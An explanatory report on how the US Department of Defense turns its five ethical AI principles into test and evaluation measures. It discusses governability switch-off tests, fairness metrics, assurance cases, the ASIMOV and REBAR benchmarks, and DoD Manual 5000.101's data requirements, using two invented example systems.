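# Testing whether deployed military AI systems follow stated ethical principles

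## What are the ethical principles, and what is test and evaluation?

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, adopted five ethical principles for its use of artificial intelligence: that it be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DoD also has a much older practice called test and evaluation, in which its staff collect data on how equipment performs and use the data to judge whether the equipment is fit for its purpose. Anyone who wants to know whether a military AI system follows the principles will probably look to test and evaluation, since DoD already relies on it to find out whether equipment works.

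DoD uses "artificial intelligence" to mean the ability of machines to do tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions or taking action. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Maven, one of DoD's best-known AI projects, began in 2017 and picks out objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look.

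### The wording of the principles

The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee to the Secretary of Defense, recommended five ethical principles for AI in October 2019 and explained its reasoning in a supporting paper, *AI Principles*. Over a year of work, the Board held two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI specialists and two practical exercises with DoD leaders and staff. It also interviewed dozens of people, including human rights experts and venture capitalists. Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five principles about four months after the recommendation. He kept the Board's names for them, but the text in the Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, differs from the Board's in several places.

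| Principle | What DoD adopted in 2020 | Where the Board's 2019 text differed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | DoD personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | "Human beings" remain responsible, for outcomes as well |
| Equitable | DoD takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" in AI | DoD takes steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people |
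| Traceable | Relevant personnel have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, with transparent and auditable methods, data sources and design documents | Technical experts have that understanding |
| Reliable | Each AI capability has "explicit, well-defined uses", and DoD tests and assures its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life | "Domain of use" in place of "uses", and robustness in place of effectiveness |
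| Governable | DoD designs AI to fulfil its intended functions, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour | Either a human or an automatic mechanism may do the disengaging, and the text names escalatory behaviour |

Some of these edits change what a tester would have to look for. The Board wanted people to answer for the development, deployment, use and outcomes of AI systems, and DoD dropped outcomes. DoD also dropped the condition that bias harm someone, so more kinds of bias count, but it replaced "avoid" with "minimize", so some bias may remain. Neither text gives a figure for how much bias is acceptable.

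The governable principle is also loosely worded. Read literally, DoD's sentence means that the Department has the ability to detect unintended consequences, whereas the Board plainly meant that the AI system should have it. A tester would want to know which is intended, because testing whether software can detect its own faults is different from testing whether a headquarters can detect them.

Only the reliable principle mentions testing. The responsible and equitable principles describe how people should act: with judgment and care, and by taking deliberate steps to reduce bias. An evaluator could find no measurable bias in a system whose developers took no such steps, or find bias despite the developers' efforts.

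### Policy, not law

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, Congress gave a senior DoD official the duty to help develop ethical, legal and other policies for AI, but left their content to DoD. Esper set out the principles in a memorandum, so they are department policy, and a later Secretary could replace them with another memorandum. The law of war, treaties and Title 10 of the US Code (the statutes governing the armed forces) bound DoD's use of AI before 2020 and still do. DoD presented the principles as an addition to them, for cases where AI raises new ambiguities.

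The Defense Innovation Board described its five principles as "normative", meaning that they should guide action, and it expected that one principle would override another in some contexts. This complicates scoring a system on all five, because a shortfall on one might result from a deliberate choice to favor another.

In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum, Department of Defense (2021). She applied them to all of DoD's AI "of any scale", for warfighting and business alike, so that a payroll tool falls under the same five principles as a targeting aid. She also laid down six tenets for what DoD calls Responsible AI, its programme to put the principles into practice:

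- governance: structures for oversight and accountability, both across DoD and inside each of its components (the military services, defence agencies and so on);
- warfighter trust: training, together with a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users;
- product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and guidance for every stage of buying and building AI, with an engineering and risk management approach;
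- requirements validation: putting Responsible AI into the formal requirements that an AI product must meet;
- ecosystem: cooperation with universities, industry and allies;
- workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people who understand the subject.

Only the warfighter trust tenet mentions testing, but requirements validation may matter more to testers, because they check equipment against its requirements and can't check it against a principle that never became one.

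Hicks wanted a final plan within 150 days, by October 2021, but DoD issued it in 2022 as the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. The plan breaks the six tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigns them to particular offices. According to GAO, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance and the components carry it out, finding the staff and resources themselves. CDAO took over in 2022 from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office that first coordinated the principles.

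The programme still exists, but its emphasis has changed. In a January 2026 strategy, the Secretary of Defense put speed first and said that Responsible AI means using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In its October 2026 report, GAO still describes Responsible AI as the way DoD implements the five principles.

### Two invented systems

Two imaginary products, one from each end of the range that Hicks described, make the testing vocabulary easier to follow.

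The vehicle marker is a neural network, trained on labelled footage, that processes drone video. It draws a box round each object it classifies as a vehicle, adds a type (car, truck, tank) and a confidence score, and displays the result to a human operator. The operator decides what to report, and commanders decide whether to strike. The marker does not control any weapons, but drawing a box round a farm truck could lead to an attack on the truck.

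The records summariser is a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. It condenses a service member's medical and personnel files, perhaps several hundred pages, into a one-page summary for a doctor or personnel officer who must decide, for example, whether that person is fit to deploy or ready for promotion. The summary may omit a drug allergy or include a disciplinary finding that is not in the files, and a busy reader may never open them to check.

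### How DoD tests equipment

Testing and evaluation are separate activities. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), explains that testers collect data, and evaluators analyse it and compare expected with actual performance to inform a decision. The decision may be to continue development, buy in quantity or send the equipment to units.

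Developmental testing starts while officials are still writing the requirements. The programme manager, who is responsible for delivering the system, uses it to find problems, reduce risk and check that the product meets its contract and technical specifications. The Department of Defense's *DOD Instruction 5000.89* (2020) lists many tasks for this testing, including supplying data to trace failures to their causes, assessing safety and judging whether the system is ready for operational testing. For the vehicle marker, engineers would run the network on stored video in which people had already labelled every vehicle. They would count the vehicles it missed and the boxes it drew round sheds and rocks, and compare both counts with the numbers in the contract.

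Operational testing is meant to show whether people can do their jobs with the equipment. Each military department has an operational test agency that plans and runs the tests. The agency reports directly to the chief of its service, so it is independent of the programme it evaluates. Under the Department of Defense's *DOD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the agency must test the version that will be fielded, or a representative one, with typical military users in realistic combat conditions. For programmes under central oversight, federal law allows the manufacturer's employees to take part only to the extent that they would help run or maintain the system in combat. A contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for evaluating it.

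To test the vehicle marker, ordinary drone crews would fly with it over a test range, in poor light and against decoys and jamming, and the agency would record what they found and missed. Combat conditions are less relevant to the records summariser. For business systems, the 2020 instruction calls for actual users to work through complete transactions in a test environment before the system goes live. Here, personnel officers would decide realistic cases from the summaries.

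The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sits above the agencies and oversees the larger or more sensitive programmes. The director's office approves their operational test plans in writing and reports to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the equipment is effective and suitable for combat. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and the number had recovered only to 45 by that September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some programmes had finished testing or ended, but GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office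 also lost two directorates, one of which had dealt with emerging technologies.

### The master plan

Before testing starts, a team of testers, engineers and users draws up a test and evaluation master plan. At a minimum, it contains the objectives, measures, and entry and exit conditions for each phase, the schedule, the data testers must collect and the funding. It also links each upcoming decision to the information the decision-maker will need. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.100* (2024) treats the plan as an agreement between the programme manager and the testers on what to test and why.

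If the agreed plan for the vehicle marker has a measure for missed tanks but none for civilian trucks marked as military, testers have no agreed obligation to count the trucks, and nobody has set aside range time for it. Test and evaluation can do little with an ethical principle until the plan includes it as a measure with a threshold or some other criterion. DoD has recognised this gap, and the manual makes CDAO responsible for issuing guidance on requirements and testability so that AI-enabled systems can "demonstrate adherence" to the five principles.

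### "Effective" and "suitable"

DOT&E uses two words in its verdicts that have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech. A 2024 Department of Defense instruction defines operational effectiveness as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions in realistic, contested conditions, taking survivability and lethality into account. The definition covers the people in the unit as well as their equipment. A system that marks vehicles on a screen with excellent accuracy could therefore fail if its boxes cluttered the screen so badly that crews switched it off, and a mediocre one could pass if it directed tired operators to the right part of the picture.

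Operational suitability is the degree to which a system can go into field use and stay there satisfactorily. It covers many considerations, including availability, reliability, safety, maintenance, staffing, training and the interface between human and machine. "Reliability" here is an engineering term meaning roughly how long a system runs without failing. A system can be reliable in this sense without meeting the ethical principle of reliability, which also calls for defined uses, security and assurance throughout the system's life. This vocabulary comes closest to the ethical principles in the master plan manual, where the Department of Defense includes users' workload, their trust in the system and their "capacity for responsible use" among the measures of suitability.

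### Verification and validation

Engineers also distinguish verification, checking that a product matches its specification, from validation, checking that it is right for its intended use. DoD's 2024 instruction defines the two terms only for models and simulations that stand in for real tests, but the distinction also applies to equipment. If the contract for the vehicle marker requires 95 per cent accuracy on daytime desert footage and the network achieves it, engineers have verified the network, but they have not validated it for a unit that flies at night over forest. Similarly, the specification for the records summariser might set a maximum length and a reading level, and a summary could meet both while leaving out the most important diagnosis.

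Developmental testing does most of the verifying and operational testing most of the validating, though the two overlap. The Air Force traditionally kept them as separate phases for aircraft. A system that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers. One that passed moved on to operational testing, and if it failed there, it returned to the developmental stage. The National Academies committee judged that this arrangement had served most weapons well for some 70 years but fails for AI. The committee argued that testing has to continue after fielding because deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and developers must keep retraining them. It found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for this continued testing. The Department of Defense has since issued *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing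 of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A guidebook on developmental testing of these systems followed in February 2025, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

### What a pass would have to cover

Suppose both invented systems pass their tests. Crews with the vehicle marker find convoys sooner than crews without it, and the test agency reports it effective and suitable. That result bears directly on the reliable principle. But a commander can learn little from it about whether operators exercised judgment or accepted every box, or whether the network errs more often on the kinds of vehicle that civilians in one region drive, unless the master plan included those questions. The records summariser might save personnel officers hours a week with few errors overall, and still drop relevant history more often from reservists' files than from full-time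 soldiers' files. Before testers could report that either system had passed on all five principles, they would have to observe both the software and the people who build and use it.

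## How can an ethical principle be turned into a test?

"Appropriate levels of judgment and care" cannot be measured directly, so someone first has to decide what a careful drone crew would do that a careless one would not, and how often the crew must do it. Turning a principle into a test result requires four things. A claim applies the principle to one system, in a sentence that could turn out to be false. A measure is a quantity that bears on the claim, such as the time a crew needs to switch the system off. A threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail. Evidence is what testers or auditors collect to compare with the threshold.

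CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the text of its Responsible AI Toolkit, similarly recommends that teams state in operational terms what the system must do, translate that into functions, and then translate each function into technical specifications.

Different offices may read the same words differently. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that cybersecurity staff talk about threats and exploits, safety engineers about hazards and mishaps, and ethics or legal offices about compliance and bias. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats standard definitions as a foundational task because the five principles alone are not enough to guide development, buying and operations.

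Better definitions would not remove the need for judgment. A tester can tell whether a crew met a five-second threshold, but whoever writes the claim and sets the threshold decides whether five seconds is a fair reading of "governable".

### "Governable" on the vehicle marker

The governable principle covers both detecting unintended effects and being able to switch a system off. For the vehicle marker, the imaginary drone-video network, unintended behaviour might include drawing boxes round sheds, drawing boxes that lag two seconds behind moving trucks, or giving high confidence scores on footage too smoky for anyone to read. Testers could check the claim that when the marker's output becomes unfit for use during a flight, the crew finds out quickly and can remove the boxes without losing the video.

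| What testers measure | Threshold (invented) |
|---|---|
| Planted faults that lead to a software warning or a crew report within 10 seconds | At least 90 per cent |
| Warnings on flights without a fault | At most one in four flight hours |
| Time from the warning until the boxes disappear from every screen | 5 seconds or less in 95 per cent of trials |
| Video feed after switch-off | No interruption in any trial |

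To get these figures, testers would introduce faults. They could smear mud on the lens, set off smoke on the range, park vehicles of a type absent from the training footage, or load software with a deliberate delay. They would also run some flights without faults to check for false warnings, because a marker that warned constantly would catch every fault but crews would soon ignore it.

The five-second limit should be based on how the unit works. If crews usually study a box for 20 seconds before they report a sighting, five seconds leaves them time to withhold the report. But if another program collects the boxes every second and forwards them, headquarters will already have several false boxes by then, which is why the table specifies every screen.

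Together, the thresholds also allow more failures than a commander might expect. If the marker only just met them, the crew would learn of 90 faults in 100 within ten seconds and clear the boxes in time for 95 per cent of those, or 85 or 86 faults. False boxes could still be on screen after 15 seconds for as many as one fault in seven.

Good evidence would include time-stamped logs from the aircraft and every display, recorded with the software version that units will receive and with ordinary crews who did not know when a fault was coming. The test would need enough trials, since 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate above one in ten. At least some trials would need real hardware. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the ethics of autonomous systems, lists the reliability of a hardware kill switch among the things it cannot quantify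 in simulation. A developer's statement that the marker has an off button would be weak evidence, as would a demonstration by an engineer who was already waiting to press it.

### What each principle describes

The example works fairly well because most of the governable principle describes equipment. The other principles are more mixed.

| Principle | What it mainly describes | What an evaluator could examine |
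|---|---|---|
| Responsible | The conduct of people who develop, deploy and use AI | Whether crews reject planted false boxes; who has authority to stop the system |
| Equitable | Developers' efforts to reduce bias | Design records; error rates for different groups |
| Traceable | Records, and what staff understand | Whether staff can reconstruct one output from logs and data; what operators know about the system's limits |
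| Reliable | A system within its defined uses | Error rates, breakdowns, resistance to attack |
| Governable | Mostly a system, partly the people who watch it | Detection of faults; time to switch off |

A test flight can supply most of the evidence for "reliable". An auditor could check "traceable" without a new flight by picking one box that the network drew during last month's flights and asking the programme office which version drew it, what footage developers had trained that version on, and who approved it.

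The "Responsible" principle includes a promise that DoD personnel will "remain responsible" in the future. An evaluator can check that a named officer has the authority, training and information to withdraw the marker from use, but no advance test can show whether the officer's superiors will hold anyone to account after a bad strike. For the deployment stage, CDAO does ask teams for evidence about people, including whether user training succeeded, what protects whistleblowers and how auditors will check operational users as well as components.

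### Two measures of fairness

"Equitable" is hard to test for a different reason, which is that several reasonable measures of bias can give conflicting results. Suppose the imaginary records summariser flags people when it finds a medical condition that might prevent deployment, and doctors later establish who really has one. Such a condition affects 200 of 1,000 full-time soldiers and 100 of 1,000 reservists. In both groups, the summariser flags 90 per cent of the people with a condition and 10 per cent of those without one.

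| | Full-time soldiers | Reservists | Reservists after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| False flags | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| Share of people without a condition who get a flag | 10% | 10% | 4.4% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 69% | 50% | 69% |

The tool is fair by one measure, because a soldier and a reservist in the same state of health are equally likely to be flagged. But flags are correct 69 per cent of the time for soldiers and only half the time for reservists, which makes the tool unfair by another measure. A doctor who treated all flags alike would call in too many healthy reservists.

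The developers could adjust the tool to give reservists only 40 false flags. A flag would then be equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a healthy full-time soldier would be more than twice as likely as a healthy reservist to be wrongly flagged.

Further tuning can't remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group with a condition, *h* the share of those people the tool flags, and *f* the share of everyone else it flags. The share of flags that are correct is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If *h* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, this share differs too, unless the tool makes no false flags or no correct ones.

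The better measure depends on what a false flag does. If it keeps people from a deployment they need for promotion, equal rates of false flags seem more important. If doctors use flags to ration appointments, it may matter more that a flag means the same thing on every file. In the toolkit, CDAO asks teams which "operationalization of 'fairness'" suits their purpose and how errors affect different sub-populations, but lets them decide. DoD's principle doesn't settle the choice either, because a team could take deliberate steps to minimise either kind of gap. The team should at least choose before testing, or it could report whichever measure the tool passes.

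### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The Defense Innovation Unit, a DoD office that works with commercial technology companies, issued Responsible AI guidelines in 2021. CDAO built its toolkit on these guidelines and their worksheets. It also drew on a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an engineering standard on ethical concerns in design. A DoD testing manual cites the toolkit.

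A web application guides a project team through six activities, abbreviated SHIELD: set foundations, hone operationalizations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect through continuous monitoring. The team turns principles into measures in the second activity. It writes Statements of Concern, each of which describes a risk or an opportunity in a sentence or two and estimates its impact and likelihood. It then proposes ways to address each one and ways to assess whether those responses work.

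For the vehicle marker, a Statement of Concern might be that the network will label farm trucks as military where farmers drive old army vehicles. The team could add training footage from such places, and testers could count false military labels per 100 farm trucks. CDAO asks whether every such concern has a "benchmark of success and failure", and whether there is a process to stop the system or roll it back to an earlier version. At the test stage, CDAO tells teams to go back and confirm that the way they measure concepts suits the use and the ethical principles. This is useful because an error in how concepts are measured would undermine every later number.

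The toolkit also lists more than 70 tools, most of them open-source industry products that CDAO does not endorse. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, describe several types that roughly match the different kinds of principle: software that detects bias or explains outputs, data cards and model cards that record where a system came from, and checklists for people's decisions. In February 2024 an oversight dashboard was still in development, and versions of the toolkit for generative AI and for reviews of autonomous weapons were planned. CDAO has since added a generative AI toolkit alongside the original.

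The main weakness is that teams assess themselves. CDAO calls the toolkit a "self-evaluation resource" and still describes it as a minimum viable product (an early version with only basic features) on a page recent enough to use the name Department of War. Yet CDAO states in *Responsible AI*, an undated overview, that DoD does not develop or deploy AI unless it is "aligned with" the principles. A completed toolkit is decent evidence that developers thought about bias and kept records, but without attached test results it does little to show that the marker can tell a farm truck from an army truck.

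### Arguments and scores

CDAO warned in a 2022 information sheet, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation*, that there would be no "magic 'RAI' numbers to set requirements against". Programmes would instead have to combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that ties each claim about a system to evidence.

Kapusta and colleagues, at CDAO, the non-profit MITRE Corporation and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, provide a framework for building such a case. The top claim in every case is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes throughout its life without unacceptable risks. The developers break this into smaller claims and agree what evidence each needs and who will review it. They then test, fix and retest until the reviewers accept the case. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it at intervals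 and after major changes.

For the vehicle marker, the claim about switching off could depend on four smaller claims: faults produce warnings, crews know what the warnings mean, the switch clears every screen, and software updates don't break the switch. The planted-fault flights would support the first three but provide no evidence about updates. A reviewer who had the claims written out would probably notice the gap.

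An assurance case can also expose a risk that separate reviews miss. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot whose mechanical parts satisfy a safety board and whose software satisfies penetration testers. Neither the board nor the testers check whether an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to confuse a neural network, could make the robot move dangerously.

Kapusta and colleagues deliberately specify no acceptable level of performance or risk, so each programme must still set its own thresholds. They call a system "assured" when its stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. A weak system could therefore count as assured if its reviewers are easily satisfied. Because the top claim concerns outcomes and risks, a case could also look complete without any claim about operators' judgment.

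*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a score for DoD's developmental testers, which would be quicker to read than an argument. The score is based on checklists of choices made during development. They cover whether the requirements identify potential biases and provide for activity logs and a way for users to report bad recommendations. The answers also shape the test plan. For example, if nobody has defined the hardware's limits, testers should run the hardware until it fails.

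This approach looks more useful for planning tests than for judging ethics. The score measures how people build a system, and Pomales and Charnetzki use NIST's definition of trustworthiness, which concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A system could protect its data perfectly and still mark the wrong trucks. In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate their recommendations in pilots.

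Any total score also allows a good result in one area to hide a bad one in another. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) avoids this by requiring a system to meet a minimum standard at each of five gates: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness.

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, combine ethical attributes using weights that a computer calculates from how much each attribute varies across simulations. In one of their examples, casualties stay high in every scenario and therefore get less weight. This is defensible when a commander is choosing between plans that would all kill about the same number of people, but it would be a perverse way to decide whether a weapon is acceptable. Akay and colleagues also assume that someone has already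 solved the harder problem of designing good ethical measures.

### ASIMOV and ethical difficulty

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for DoD, is trying to solve that problem for autonomous weapons. It asked for proposals in *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). ASIMOV contractors build benchmarks rather than weapons. The benchmarks are supposed to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a given weapon is to handle it, on a scale modelled on the readiness levels engineers use for new technology.

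By December 2024 DARPA had awarded seven contracts, including one worth $3.9 million to a team led by the software company Kitware (2024). The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in an announcement by DARPA (2024), "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

DARPA planned two 12-month phases and set numerical targets for the benchmarks themselves. Coverage is the share of scenarios that a benchmark can measure, with targets of 80 per cent in the first phase and 95 per cent in the second. Repeatability is the share of trials in which it returns the correct level, with targets of 68 and then 95 per cent. In DARPA's worked example, however, 50 similar scenarios produce the same score 30 times, and DARPA counts this as 60 per cent repeatability. By that calculation, a benchmark that returned the same wrong score every time would be perfectly repeatable. DARPA planned to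 have an advisory group on ethics and law review the results from a human point of view, and the value of the scores depends heavily on whether the group can spot such errors.

The solicitation also shows that the first step can easily go wrong. In its table of examples, DARPA lists the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system under "reliable", although DoD's text puts it under "governable". If one contractor followed the table and another followed DoD's text, they could fly the same drone, record the same switch-off times and report different scores for both principles.

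Diller and colleagues published results for their benchmark, REBAR, in May 2026. REBAR very probably comes from ASIMOV, since DARPA funded the work and several of the team are at Kitware. The team divided the five principles into 43 key attributes, then 121 values, actions and behaviours, and finally 135 observables that a computer can score from a simulation. For one observable, a drone passes if it detects a vehicle with a confidence of at least 0.35 in half the frames where the vehicle appears.

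Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simulated quadcopter that searched an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reported what it found. The 215 versions of the scenario varied the direction of approach, the targets' concealment, and the density and proximity of civilians. The drone classified people and vehicles well and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in the easier scenarios, and an ordinary test of mission success would have missed this failure. They concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where bystanders are likely.

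REBAR's two scores need to be read together, though. Each run gets a readiness score, which is the difficulty of the easiest item the drone passed, and a confidence figure, which is the share of items it passed. In an example with three items of difficulty 30, 50 and 80, a drone that passes all three gets a readiness score of 30 with 100 per cent confidence. If it fails only the easiest item, its readiness score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 66 per cent. A buyer who saw only the readiness score would therefore prefer the worse drone.

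Difficulty ratings can also be odd. Diller and colleagues rate a scenario by its easiest feature, so that a pass never overstates what a system can do. In their sample table for vehicle detection, a flight at maximum altitude in thick fog rates only 10 out of 100 if there is no rain, so a failure there would look like a failure on an easy test. The table's factors (time of day, rain, fog and altitude) determine how hard the vehicle is to see, whereas DARPA wanted ASIMOV to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, separately from how well they recognise objects.

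Diller and colleagues report detailed scores for only five of the 43 attributes, all of them about what the drone does. The results do not include operators' judgment or developers' efforts to reduce bias. Diller and colleagues also admit that breaking down the principles takes a lot of work by people who understand both robotics and the military task.

### What DoD has settled since 2023

In October 2023, DOT&E still considered the subject unfinished. In *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Alexander (2023) listed new metrics for the "ethical, responsible and accountable aspects" of DoD guidance among DOT&E's research priorities. She also warned that the services might field AI before testers knew how to test it adequately.

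DoD has since gained a fuller toolkit, a procedure for assurance cases and at least one benchmark with results, but none of these sets common pass marks for the five principles. A 2025 analysis on the website The Republic of Agora found no indication of department-wide metrics for military AI, although it noted that individual programmes sometimes have excellent ones.

Some of this is deliberate, as CDAO's warning about magic numbers suggests, and it would make little sense to give a payroll tool and a targeting aid the same switch-off time. But DoD could standardise the measures and still let the thresholds vary. If every programme started the clock at the same moment and counted the same screens, commanders could compare switch-off times across systems, even if the limit was two seconds for one and an hour for another.

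### Is passing a proxy the same as being ethical?

A switch-off time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. With any of these methods, a system can pass every proxy test and still be part of something wrong.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz presses a broad version of it in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), where she holds that responsibility in war remains a human affair. She wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what would make weapons legally compliant. Testing cannot answer her question, because the vehicle marker might satisfy all five principles and still lead to more strikes by making them easier.

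Tests can refute a claim even when they cannot prove it. This is a good reply to the narrower objection, which accepts the five principles but denies that tests can show compliance with them. Fifty clean trials do not prove that crews will always be able to clear the marker's boxes in five seconds, but if the boxes stay on screen for a minute in ten trials, the claim is false. Even without a complete theory of ethical drones, Diller and colleagues could conclude that theirs should stay away from bystanders.

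However, a failed test refutes only the claim. It shows that the system violates the principle only if a governable system would have to satisfy that claim. A programme office that dislikes the result can say that the five-second threshold was too strict, which is a good reason to agree thresholds in the master plan, before anyone has seen a result.

Tests can refute some principles more easily than others. If staff can't reconstruct any of the marker's outputs, the marker is not traceable. If a crew accepts every planted false box, it is not exercising much judgment, though a crew that rejects them all may know that it is being tested. "Equitable" is harder to refute because it requires only deliberate steps against bias, so a large gap in error rates between soldiers and reservists would not be enough. Evidence that the developers never checked for bias would be much more damaging, and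 it would come from an audit of their files.

Developers may also learn to satisfy the proxy. If every test of the marker uses mud and smoke, they can train its warning system to recognise mud and smoke, and the pass rate will rise even if the system handles other faults little better than before. The test agency can make this harder by keeping some kinds of fault secret and replacing them once developers have seen them.

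## What do DoD's test rules require?

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had the first chance to build DoD's five ethical principles into testing. It was coordinating the principles in 2021, when Deputy Secretary Hicks called for a testing framework as part of Responsible AI. The center closed in 2022, and DoD wrote most of its detailed rules for testing AI in 2024 and early 2025.

Several of these documents only advise testers. The binding procedures are in DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational testing. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense ordered the creation of a board that can waive such requirements when they slow the use of AI.

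### Advice on testing AI

Four frameworks from CDAO (2024) divide the testing of an AI system by level, from the model on its own to a unit using the system in the field.

| Framework | What testers examine | A question about the vehicle marker |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model, its data and its algorithms, including bias, resilience and drift | Does the network miss more trucks in one region than in another? |
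| Human-systems integration | Users' trust and mental workload, and how transparent the AI is to them | Do tired operators accept boxes without looking? |
| Systems integration | Whether the AI works reliably and securely with other equipment | Do the boxes reach headquarters in the right place and on time? |
| Operational | Effectiveness, suitability and survivability in realistic conditions | Do crews find convoys sooner, even under jamming? |

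Drift is a change in the data that a fielded model meets, or in its performance, after testers have finished with it.

A system can pass at one level and fail at the next. The imaginary marker might draw its boxes accurately on stored footage, but a slow link might delay their display until the trucks had moved. CDAO places bias at the model level and trust at the human level, so evidence on "equitable" and "responsible" would come from different tests, probably run by different specialists. CDAO described the frameworks as a first step and promised guidebooks with more technical detail.

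The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can change the output, and the output depends in complicated ways on the training data. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and a large language model may have billions. Developers also change these systems quickly. Together these factors make it hard for evaluators to generalise from particular tests to the whole system, as they must.

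The guidebook's main remedies are to involve testers from the start of development and to have them check the requirements. A requirement should be testable in practice as well as in principle. "The marker shall work in all weather" is testable in principle, but no programme has the money to keep testing until every kind of weather has occurred.

The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property. Engineers might be able to prove that the marker's switch-off command always clears the screen. Proving that the network recognises trucks would be much harder, because nobody can define a truck in drone footage precisely enough for a proof.

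### Four datasets, one of them secret

DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024. It applies to AI that any part of DoD buys through the defence acquisition system, by any route, including urgent purchases. DoD requires each programme to have a data plan covering four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning its settings | Yes |
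| Test | Measuring what the finished model can and can't do | Yes, they share it with testers |
| Independent test | Judging performance on unfamiliar and sometimes faulty inputs | No |

Keeping the fourth dataset secret guards against the common error of mistaking a lucky score for real accuracy. Suppose developers build 20 versions of the vehicle marker, each of which would classify 90 per cent of vehicles correctly in the long run, and test them all on the same 400 images. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best one will typically score almost 93 per cent by luck. It would pass a 92 per cent threshold, but on images the developers had never used, it would probably score about 90 per cent.

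Each time testers report a score after retraining, developers learn a little more about what scores well on the hidden images. The manual therefore provides for the independent dataset to grow over time, although it lists this only as something that testing "may include".

A hidden dataset can also be unrepresentative. DoD requires it to represent real operations but tells testers to build it from existing scenarios, such as those used for defence planning, and a scenario about a tank war may contain very few farm trucks. The independent dataset may even be entirely synthetic. The test plan must at least state which data are real, so a careful reader could tell if the marker had passed its test using only computer-generated vehicles.

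### How the principles enter the verdict

The manual requires an operational test agency to collect the data it needs to judge effectiveness and suitability, the same criteria DoD uses for other equipment. DoD says both judgments will be informed by evaluations of the five principles, safety, security, interpretability (how far people can make sense of the model's decisions) and the way people work with the system.

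There is no separate verdict on ethics. Suppose crews using the vehicle marker find convoys 30 per cent sooner, but in one province the marker often labels farm trucks as military. The agency has to take these errors into account, but the manual does not set how much they count, and the agency could still report that the marker is effective.

This arrangement does have an advantage. Decision-makers and Congress read verdicts on effectiveness, and they might well ignore an ethics annex.

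The most useful part for testers may be the list of what to evaluate about people. It includes whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, even outside its expected range of performance, whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission, and the quality of their instructions. Flights with planted faults could provide evidence on most of this, which would be relevant to both "responsible" and "governable".

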